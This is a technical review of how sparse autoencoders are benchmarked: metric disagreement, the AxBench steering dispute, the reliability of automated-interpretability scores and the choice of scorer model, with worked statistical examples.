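Two teams can agree on every number and still prefer different SAEs because they judge them by different metrics. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on several tests of whether latents separate concepts, but worse than TopK and BatchTopK on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Matryoshka's lead was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200 and often disappeared above that. For any comparison, they recommend training SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

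The disagreement is worse among similar SAEs. Chanin found an average rank correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for Matryoshka variants. These averages exclude metrics whose noise was larger than the differences between SAEs, which left 30 metrics for the first group and 17 for the second.

The correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing with k = 1 and k = 10 could arise if, for example, four SAEs ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst at k = 1 and C, B, D, A at k = 10, so that A fell from first to last. The ranks of A, B, C and D differ by 3, 0, 2 and 1, the squared differences add up to 14, and Spearman's formula for four items gives 1 − 14/10 = −0.4.

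This doesn't prove that the two settings measure opposite things. Random rankings of four SAEs would disagree at least this much 37.5% of the time, because nine of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of −0.4 or lower with any given order. Chanin's comparison also used only one training seed. The simpler explanation is that the variants are so close on these metrics that each setting ranks them more or less arbitrarily.

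The 0.44 should also be treated with caution, because many of the 30 metrics are the same test at different settings, such as SCR at several values of N, and may agree partly for that reason. Still, an average of 0.08 makes it easy to choose a favorable metric after seeing the results. If four equally good designs were ranked in random order on five independent metrics, each design would have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of coming first on at least one.

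### The AxBench dispute

The best-known disagreement between teams is about steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output toward a concept. One way to steer with an SAE is to add a latent's direction to the activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other ways of controlling a model and found that it performed poorly.

AxBench uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, taken from existing machine-written labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, it steers the model at 14 strengths on ten instructions. It uses half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to test it. A language model gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three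 ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

On average, SAEs scored 0.165 out of 2. DiffMean, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, scored 0.239. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615, and prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, which raised the SAEs' detection score (AUROC) from 0.695 to 0.917 but left their steering score at 0.157. They acknowledged that the machine-written labels were often shallow and that these labels accounted for at least part of the SAEs' poor results.

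Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the main problem was the choice of latents. Some latents mostly respond to the input, while others mostly affect the output. Steering with a latent that responds to the word "primary" barely affected the text at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Steering with a latent whose direction favors the word "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair.

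To find latents of the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction favors most. They then amplify the latent once on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and look at whichever of those tokens now ranks highest. If its probability is p and its rank is r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

The output score is the value of P with the latent amplified minus its value without. For a token near the top of the ranking, this is roughly the increase in its probability. They dropped latents with low output scores and reported that steering improved two- to threefold. These are the scores for the two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

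| Method | Tested by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering direction) | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
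| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the improvement came from rerunning the test with all latents, before any filtering. The rerun accounts for 0.247 of the 0.330 rise in score at layer 31 (75%) and for 29% of the rise at layer 20. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, filtering improved the steering score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher unfiltered scores come from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the model that rates responses. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate responses and took instructions from three datasets, depending on the type of concept, whereas Wu and colleagues took instructions from only one dataset.

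The order of averaging could also explain part of the increase. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of each response's ratings and then average over responses. Arad and colleagues say they first average each rating over a concept's five test responses and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one response gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. The first method gives both responses 0, so the average is 0. The second averages the ratings to 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. The second method never gives a lower score than the first, and the difference is largest when responses rated high for concept are rated low for instruction, and vice versa.

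This affects the claim that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Their lead is 0.069, but the ReFT-r1 score comes from the original test, and moving to the new test raised the SAEs' score by 0.247 even without filtering. A fair comparison would rerun ReFT-r1 on the new test and score every method on the same concepts, since filtering out a latent removes its concept from the SAEs' average but not from the other methods' averages.

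In a later reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) started from human labels instead. They compared latent activity in Gemma-2-9B with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best-matching latent-tag pairs for each site. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA score for several sites, but remained behind prompting.

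Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their original labels and got results largely consistent with AxBench. This makes it more likely that Arad and colleagues' higher unfiltered scores came from their test conditions. The output score made only a modest difference in the new experiments, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to better labels.

Their comparison with LoRA has a similar weakness to the earlier one. The LoRA score is for AxBench's original concepts, while their SAE score is for only the best-matching tags, which seem to be easier because prompting scored higher on them too. But easier tags can't fully explain why SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone, since both were tested on the same tags. They also found cases where the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to a text that clearly matched its tag, so some of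 AxBench's low scores may reflect grading errors.

Steering with more latents doesn't reliably close the remaining gap. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents on three tasks, and steering didn't improve consistently with the number of latents under any of them. Beyond some point, latents with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

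The replies give good reason to think that AxBench understated what well-chosen latents can do. But they don't overturn its finding that prompting works better, or show that SAEs match fine-tuning on a concept someone else has chosen. A user who needs to steer toward a particular concept can't drop it just because no latent matches it well.

### The model underneath the SAE

Teams also study different underlying models, and the choice of model can affect scores more than anything about the SAE. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five image models of the same size, using the same ImageNet images. The choice of image model explained more than 90% of the variance on three of their seven metrics and more than 60% on five. The SAE's settings mattered most only for reconstruction error.

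One metric measures whether a latent is active in connected regions of an image. SAEs for four of the five image models scored well on it, but those for the fifth, a masked autoencoder (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images), did no better than chance at any setting.

A benchmark can still help in choosing an SAE when the image model explains most of the variance in scores. Suppose designs A and B score 0.80 and 0.82 on one image model and 0.50 and 0.52 on another. The image model explains 99.6% of the variance, but B scores higher on both. The share also depends on how different the chosen models and settings are. The high percentages mainly rule out comparing scores from different image models.

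Changing the image model can also change which metrics agree. Gohil and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.70 across image models between reconstruction error and how well the reconstructed activations preserve performance on downstream tasks. They call this a divergence, so they presumably scored both metrics so that higher is better. If so, a team that compared SAEs on different image models by reconstruction error would tend to prefer the ones that do worse on those tasks.

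The same problem appears in milder form across language models. On sae-probes with k = 1, Chanin's Llama SAE averaged 0.742 and his GPT-2 SAE 0.690, while both Gemma SAEs averaged 0.763, although one has four times as many latents as the other. These SAEs also differ in design and training, so the language model may not account for the whole gap. But GPT-2 is a much weaker model, and an SAE can't recover a concept its language model barely represents.

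## How automated explanation scores are made, and what moves them

In autointerp, one language model, the explainer, describes each latent, and another, the scorer, tests the description. SAEBench's average score over 1,000 latents varies little from run to run, but a single latent's score can change a lot when a researcher draws different texts or picks another explainer.

### One latent, step by step

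SAEBench adapted its version from the pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One of their examples is a latent that responds to phrases about going back, such as "return" and "forced to retreat". The pipeline handles it in five steps:

1. Collect active texts. They ran the language model and the SAE on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, about 15% of latents were never active, so they couldn't get a score at all.
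2. Sample examples. For each remaining latent, they picked 40 texts of 32 tokens on which it was active.
3. Write an explanation. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, saw these texts with the active tokens marked and their values listed. It described this latent as responding to prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal.
4. Predict on other texts. The scorer saw the explanation and a shuffled mix of texts, five at a time, and answered 1 or 0 for each.
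5. Compare the answers with the latent's real activity. In their main tests, they used 100 active and 100 inactive texts per latent.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues test each latent on only 14 texts: ten random ones, the two that activate the latent most strongly, and two more sampled in proportion to activation. GPT-4o-mini both writes the explanations and acts as the scorer. The score is plain accuracy, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would be right on about ten of the 14 texts, or 71%.

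The rule for picking examples in step 2 can greatly change the score of a single latent. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that responds to "buffer" and related words, including the name Buffy. An explanation written from the strongest examples covered only buffers and had 74% accuracy in sorting texts. One written from examples across the whole range of activation also mentioned Buffy and had 93% accuracy. For a latent about food, accuracy was 89% with the strongest examples and 54% with the broader sample, because the explainer missed the pattern in the broader sample and wrote about prepositions and articles.

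A low score can mean either that the latent is hard to interpret or that the explainer described it poorly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* raises this problem and adapts the scoring method to work without a written explanation.

A high score can also overstate how good an explanation is, because the inactive texts are usually random and easy to rule out. Suppose a latent responds only to the football position "tight end". The explanation "American football" would score nearly as well as "tight end" on random texts, which rarely mention football. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the pipeline, pointed out in a 2024 blog post that random counterexamples are a weak test of an explanation's precision.

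### Four scores for one explanation

Researchers can test the same explanation in several ways:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the latent responds to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values, from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.
- Detection: the scorer decides whether each whole text activates the latent. SAEBench's score is of this kind.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.
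- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, as 0, 1 or 2, and the evaluation discards the 1s. It then ranks the remaining texts by the latent's activation and calculates average precision, which is high if texts with the concept come first. If the top three texts are a match, a non-match and a match, and there are no others, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

Detection and fuzzing often use AUC (also called AUROC), which counts ties as half. When the scorer only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of its accuracy on active texts and its accuracy on inactive texts. For example, a scorer that recognizes four of ten active texts and rejects nine of ten inactive ones has an AUC of (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65.

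The same explanation can score well by one method and poorly by another. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation scores. One latent scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Its explanation was that it responds to web addresses containing query parameters, which was enough to recognize correct marks but not to predict which parts of an address would activate the latent.

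Price also affects the choice of scoring method. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents, with Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per latent, would cost $588 with detection and about $18,700 with token-by-token simulation.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

The most detailed study of what moves these scores is by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They tested SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and computed all four scores while changing one thing at a time:

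- Corpus: the Pile (a broad collection of text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, or code from GitHub.
- Draw: five samples of ten texts, each taken at random from the 100 texts that activate the latent most.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- Paraphrase: the original explanation or one of three rewordings, tested on the same texts.
- SAE design: BatchTopK, Matryoshka or ReLU.

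Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Most experiments used about 250 latents, though the draw experiment on Apertus had only 159.

To measure how well a latent keeps its score, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

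An ICC of 1 means that every latent gets the same score each time, and 0 means that its score in one run provides no information about its score in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and 0.75 or more good. For repeated draws, the usual estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{ICC}} = \frac{B - W}{B + (m-1)W}$$

where m is the number of draws, B is m times the variance of the latents' average scores, and W is the average variance of one latent's scores across draws. Suppose three latents score 0.80 and 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, and 0.60 and 0.50 in two draws. Their averages are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, so B is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Each pair of scores has a variance of 0.005, so W is 0.005, and the ICC is 0.015/0.025 = 0.60.

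Their second measure suits someone who wants to study the best latents. It takes the top k latents from each of two runs and computes their overlap, which is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either list. The lift is this overlap divided by the value expected for random lists, about k/(2N − k) for N latents. With 250 latents and k = 10, the chance value is 10/490, or 0.020. Two lists that share two latents contain 18 distinct latents, so the overlap is 2/18 = 0.111 and the lift is 5.4. The highest possible lift here is 49.

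### What the ICCs look like

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
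| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation changes its score little, except on fuzzing, but changing the texts used for scoring changes it a lot. All 16 intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for the choice of corpus and the draw of texts from it are in the poor range.

Results for the top-ten lists were similar. When only the draw changed, the lift for simulation, detection and purity was between 0.8 and 2.2, so the lists shared fewer than one latent on average. With paraphrases, the lift for detection was about 43 on both models, so the lists shared roughly nine of their ten latents.

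ICC and lift can also diverge. On Pythia, changing the explainer gave detection a good ICC (0.75) but a lift of only 2.56, or about one shared latent. Ties are probably part of the reason. With ten active and ten inactive texts, detection scores can change only in steps of 0.05, and the standard deviation between latents in this experiment was also about 0.05. Many latents must have had the same score, so changing one answer could move a latent into or out of the top ten.

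A low ICC across corpora isn't necessarily a fault, because a latent for legal language, for example, may be easy to explain on one corpus and barely active on another. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. Their test also can't separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the particular sample, since changing the corpus changes both. Paulo and colleagues found that median detection scores hardly differed between two general corpora (0.74 and 0.76), but the scores of individual latents could still have changed a lot.

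### What a negative ICC means

Simulation's negative ICC means that the experiment detected no stable difference between latents. Van der Ben and colleagues interpret it as rankings that are "less consistent than chance", but the ICC estimates a share of variance, and the true share can't be negative. The estimate is negative when latents' averages differ less than expected from the noise within latents. If there are no stable differences, this happens in about half of all experiments.

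There is a second reason for the negative values here. On Apertus, the 95% confidence intervals for simulation (−0.094 to −0.006) and purity (−0.109 to −0.045) are entirely below zero, which ordinary noise shouldn't often produce. The average scores for each draw suggest why:

| Score and model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
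| Simulation, Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.554 | 0.623 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.559 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.398 | 0.283 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.604 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.601 |

Simulation and purity scores rise and fall for all latents together, in almost the same way on two unrelated language models, so the cause is probably in the evaluation procedure. For example, a seed might fix the same order or the same strength of test texts for every latent.

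The version of the ICC used for draws treats such a shared shift as noise within each latent. If s is the variance of the draw averages, b the variance of stable differences between latents, and e the remaining noise, the estimate for five draws comes out at about

$$\frac{5b - s}{5b + 5e + 4s}$$

With no stable differences (b = 0), the ICC is below zero whenever the draws differ in difficulty. For simulation on Pythia, the published averages and standard deviations give s ≈ 0.057 and b + e ≈ 0.072. An ICC of −0.021 then implies b ≈ 0.009, so stable differences make up about 12% of the variance once the shared shift is removed. The same calculation gives 12% for purity on Pythia, 4% for simulation on Apertus, and 1% for purity on Apertus. These figures are rough, but they support the main finding that individual latents' scores on these two metrics are very unreliable, though not worse than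 chance.

The shared shift also accounts for most of the variation in the study's most striking example, latent 2208 on Pythia. This latent got nearly the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, while its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues use it to argue, correctly, that similar explanations don't guarantee similar scores. But in four of the five draws, its score was within 0.09 of the average for all latents.

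### Why SAEBench's average still repeats

Chanin found a CV of 0.5% for autointerp on the larger Gemma SAE. This is compatible with an ICC of 0.18 for detection because the CV is for an average over 1,000 latents, while the ICC is for individual latents. If the noise is independent across latents, averaging over 1,000 of them divides its standard deviation by √1000, or about 32.

The detection results of van der Ben and colleagues include both patterns. On Apertus, the five draw averages in the table above have a CV of about 0.3%, although the ICC for single latents is only 0.07. On Pythia, the CV is 1.1% and the ICC is 0.18. The noise in their simulation scores doesn't average out, because the shared shift moved the mean from −0.12 to 0.52 on about 240 latents. Mean simulation and purity scores aren't stable across draws, although they describe mean scores as stable across most conditions.

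Chanin's two versions of the autointerp test allow a rough estimate of the noise in single latents. Multiplying his standard deviations of 0.004 (new latents in each run) and 0.002 (the same latents every time) by √1000 gives about 0.126 and 0.063 for single scores. The first number includes real differences between latents as well as measurement noise, and the second should include only noise. It amounts to about one wrong answer in 14 (0.071). The implied ICC is

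$$1 - \left(\frac{0.002}{0.004}\right)^2 = 0.75$$

This would be good reliability for a single latent, far above what van der Ben and colleagues found for draws. But it depends on two standard deviations from five runs each. Even if the choice of latents made no difference, the first would come out at least twice as large as the second about 10% of the time. The other three SAEs also show a smaller gap or none:

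| SAE | Standard deviation, new latents | Standard deviation, same latents | Implied ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 65,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.44 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 |

An ICC of zero for the smaller Gemma SAE is hard to believe, because the fixed set of latents scored 0.829 on average and the random sets scored 0.820. If the choice of latents didn't matter, the difference between these averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.002. The fixed set seems to contain latents that are somewhat easier to explain. This difference may also account for the borderline autointerp result in Chanin's comparison with published scores, since the published score of 0.828 is what one would expect if the SAEBench team's run used the same latents.

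For comparing two SAEs, then, the noise in single latents does little harm as long as the sample is large and the draws don't shift every score together. For choosing latents to study or to steer with, a single score is much less useful. Repeating the draw helps. If one draw has an ICC of ρ, the average of m draws has an ICC of

$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.178, the value for detection on Pythia, five draws give 0.52, and it takes 14 to reach 0.75.

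### Whether the pipeline matters more than the SAE

The headline claim of van der Ben and colleagues is that choices in the pipeline cause more variance than the SAE design does. These are the percentages from their appendix:

| Model | Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
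| Pythia | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The main text gives somewhat different numbers, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation with Pythia, and 11% instead of 15% for the effect of design on detection with Apertus.

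These percentages understate how much the SAE design matters. Each row adds up to about 100, which leaves nothing for differences between latents or for residual noise. The published equation has a term for latents but none for residual noise or paraphrases, so any noise is counted under one of the named sources.

The comparison between corpus and SAE design is also uneven. Changing the corpus gives the same latents new scores, so the corpus share can include every change in an individual latent's score, even when these changes cancel out in the average. Different SAE designs have different latents that can't be paired up, so only a change in the average score can count as an effect of design.

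Comparing averages with averages is fairer. For detection on Pythia, the averages ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across the three designs. The variance of the averages is 0.00018 for corpus, 0.00014 for design, and at most 0.00004 each for draw, explainer and paraphrase. By this measure, design accounts for about a third of the total instead of 1%. The four pipeline choices together still account for more than design, but corpus is the only one that does so individually. For simulation, design's share would still be only about 9%, because the averages varied so much between draws.

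Van der Ben and colleagues describe every difference between designs on Apertus as small, but in their table of averages, BatchTopK scores 0.700 on detection and Matryoshka 0.619, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The design may not have caused this gap. The same BatchTopK SAE, apparently with the same corpus and explainer, averaged 0.694 in the corpus experiment, 0.617 in the explainer experiment and 0.703 in the paraphrase experiment. Something the paper doesn't describe changed the score by as much as the supposed effect of design.

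The study therefore gives good reason not to compare autointerp scores from papers with different pipelines. It gives much weaker evidence about comparisons between SAEs scored with the same corpus, explainer and scorer.

### How far the results generalize

The small number of test texts probably explains much of the instability. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per latent, ten times as many, and half of their detection scores fell between 0.63 and 0.85. In the draw experiment on Pythia, the standard deviation between latents was only 0.05 to 0.06. The random choice of texts could produce that much spread by itself. If a scorer recognized 24% of active texts for every latent and never made a mistake on inactive ones, scores would average 0.62, and with only ten active texts per latent, their standard deviation would be about 0.07.

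Some latents had even fewer texts. Each corpus contained 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), compared with 2 million in SAEBench. On the Pile, 258 of the sampled Pythia latents had at least one active text, but only 143 had ten.

Fuzzing may have scored poorly because of this implementation, since Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76. Here its averages were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every experiment, and guessing would score 0.50. Scores that close to guessing leave few differences between latents to reproduce.

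The paper's descriptions of the metrics also don't match its printed prompts:

- It defines simulation as a prediction for each token, but the prompt asks for one number per text.
- It describes fuzzing as guessing about masked tokens, but the prompt shows the tokens with marks around them.
- It states in one place that purity doesn't depend on a language model, but the prompt asks one to rate every text.
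- It calls the test texts held out, but it describes both the explainer's examples and the active texts for detection as the ten strongest.

If the code follows the prompts, the simulation results come from an easier and coarser test than the usual one and may not apply to token-by-token simulation.

Van der Ben and colleagues mostly changed one factor at a time, so they can't tell, for instance, whether a better explainer would make scores less sensitive to the draw. They also used only one scorer, so they couldn't measure how much the choice of scorer matters, though Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower scores. The model that did the scoring also wrote the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity and from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation, while detection rose slightly.

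### The Stability Check and the checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check that researchers can run before they interpret their scores. It repeats the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the draw. A metric passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of its top-k lists is at least 2.

The ICC half of the check would catch single-latent scores that depend on a lucky sample. Changing the corpus or the explainer instead would catch latents that look interpretable only on certain texts or with a certain explainer. Checking whether the explanations stay similar doesn't work, though it would take less compute. On Pythia, explanations from different draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 even though the scores were unstable.

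The lift threshold is too low to be very useful. With 250 latents and k = 10, a lift of 2 corresponds to an average of 0.8 shared latents, so a metric could pass even if nine of the ten best latents changed with every draw. Someone who plans to study ten latents would do better to look at the number of shared latents.

The ICC can also be low when an SAE's scores are high and precise. If every latent's true score were between 0.90 and 0.92, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the ICC would be only about 0.25. For comparing SAE designs, a more relevant measure is the standard deviation of the SAE's average score across latents, measured over repeated runs. Neither measure would reveal scores that are repeatable but uninformative. This is a concern because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar scores for trained and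 untrained models in many settings.

They also propose a checklist of what every paper should report. The last column gives a problem that each entry would help a reader notice:

| Entry | What to report | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and domain | Latents that are active in one corpus but not in another |
| Sampling | Number of active examples and how they were chosen | Easier examples: simulation on Pythia averaged 0.705 with the ten strongest texts and 0.19 with ten drawn from the top 100 |
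| Draws | Number of independent draws | A list of best latents that comes from a single sample |
| Explainer | Model name and version | A change of explainer that leaves the average alone but replaces most of the top ten |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both | Unreliable scores for single latents behind a steady average |

The checklist leaves out the scorer, the number of inactive test texts, the prompts and the rule for deciding which latents are active enough to score. Without these details, a reader can't tell how much better an accuracy of 0.80 is than always answering "inactive", which gets 0.71 on SAEBench's 14 texts but 0.50 on a set of 100 active and 100 inactive texts.

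## Which model grades, and whether people agree with it

An autointerp score depends on the scorer as well as the SAE, because a latent scores well only if the scorer can apply the latent's description to new texts. SAEBench uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as both explainer and scorer.

### SAEBench's default scorer

Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from its API on January 14, 2027. SAEBench's default setup, which uses GPT-4o-mini, should work until then because OpenAI lets customers use a deprecated model until its shutdown date. The removal also affects newer work such as *ScopeSAE* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to grade 100 latents for each SAE method and checks the grades against human annotators.

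Researchers who want to compare old scores with new ones can run both scorers on the same latents before the shutdown. Chanin's repeat runs imply noise of about 0.063 in a single latent's score. If this holds for both scorers, the average difference over 1,000 latents would have a standard error of √2 × 0.063/√1000, or about 0.003, so a shift of 0.01 would be easy to detect. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested using a calibration curve to compare scores, after finding that larger and smaller scorers gave correlated scores at different levels.

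Naming a dated version of a hosted model protects against silent updates, but the provider can still retire that version. Hosted models may also give slightly different answers to identical requests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sent the same inputs twice to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Fewer than 10% of Jev's values for single tokens were exactly the same the second time, though the two sets of values correlated at 0.995 or higher.

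### Prompts and replies

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes SAEBench's procedure. The scorer receives the description and all 14 test texts in one prompt, with no tokens marked. It replies with the numbers of the texts it predicts will activate the latent, separated by commas, or with "None". A text counts as active if the latent's activation on any token exceeds 1% of its highest activation in its top texts, so a scorer that accepts only clear examples will miss some weakly active texts.

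The format of the reply matters because a program parses it. Suppose texts 2, 5, 9 and 12 are active, and the scorer identifies all four but counts from zero. Its reply will be 1, 4, 8 and 11, which is four false alarms and four misses, so the accuracy is 6/14, or 43%. If the program treated an unreadable reply as "None", the same latent would get 10/14, or 71%. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer a few worked examples and ask for a list of ones and zeros. This avoids the counting problem, but the list can have the wrong length.

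Chen had a related problem with Llama 3.1 8B. The program read the model's predictions from its 20 most likely next tokens, and 21 of the first 100 texts failed because at least one position had no number among those 20. When the program read the top 100 tokens instead, 88 of 11,590 texts failed.

### What a different scorer changes

Paulo and colleagues replaced the scorer and the explainer separately. Their standard setup used Llama 3.1 70B for both. These are median scores:

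| Setup | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B for both | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B as scorer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Llama 8B as explainer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| A person as explainer | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

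A weaker scorer lowers scores about as much as a weaker explainer does. Scoring with Llama 8B instead of Llama 70B lowered the detection score from 0.74 to 0.70, a drop as large as the difference Paulo and colleagues found between SAEs with 131,000 and 16,000 latents. If one team graded the larger SAE with Llama 8B and another graded the smaller one with Llama 70B, both might report 0.70. A stronger scorer doesn't always give higher scores. Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B but slightly lower detection scores.

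In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured how often each model agreed with GPT-4o when rating individual texts on the scale used for purity, from 0 (no match) to 2 (clear match). The last column is the unweighted average of the other three, calculated here from their figures.

| Scorer | Agreement on 0 | Agreement on 1 | Agreement on 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% | 35.6% |
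| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% | 72.5% |

Random answers would average 33%, so the 1B model barely beats guessing. Llama 70B and GPT-4o-mini have similar averages, but GPT-4o-mini misses more of the clear examples and Llama 70B produces more false positives. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama 70B could therefore raise the scores of some latents and lower those of others.

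Overall agreement would make every scorer look better than this. GPT-4o rated 85% of the texts 0, so a model that always answered 0 would agree with it 85% of the time, only slightly less than GPT-4o-mini's 88%. Because so many texts were rated 0, even a small error rate on them produces many errors. GPT-4o-mini gave a 1 or 2 to about 16,000 of them, which is close to the 19,716 texts that GPT-4o rated as clear examples. Discarding the texts rated 1 reduces this problem. GPT-4o is only a reference model, so these percentages don't show how often any scorer is right.

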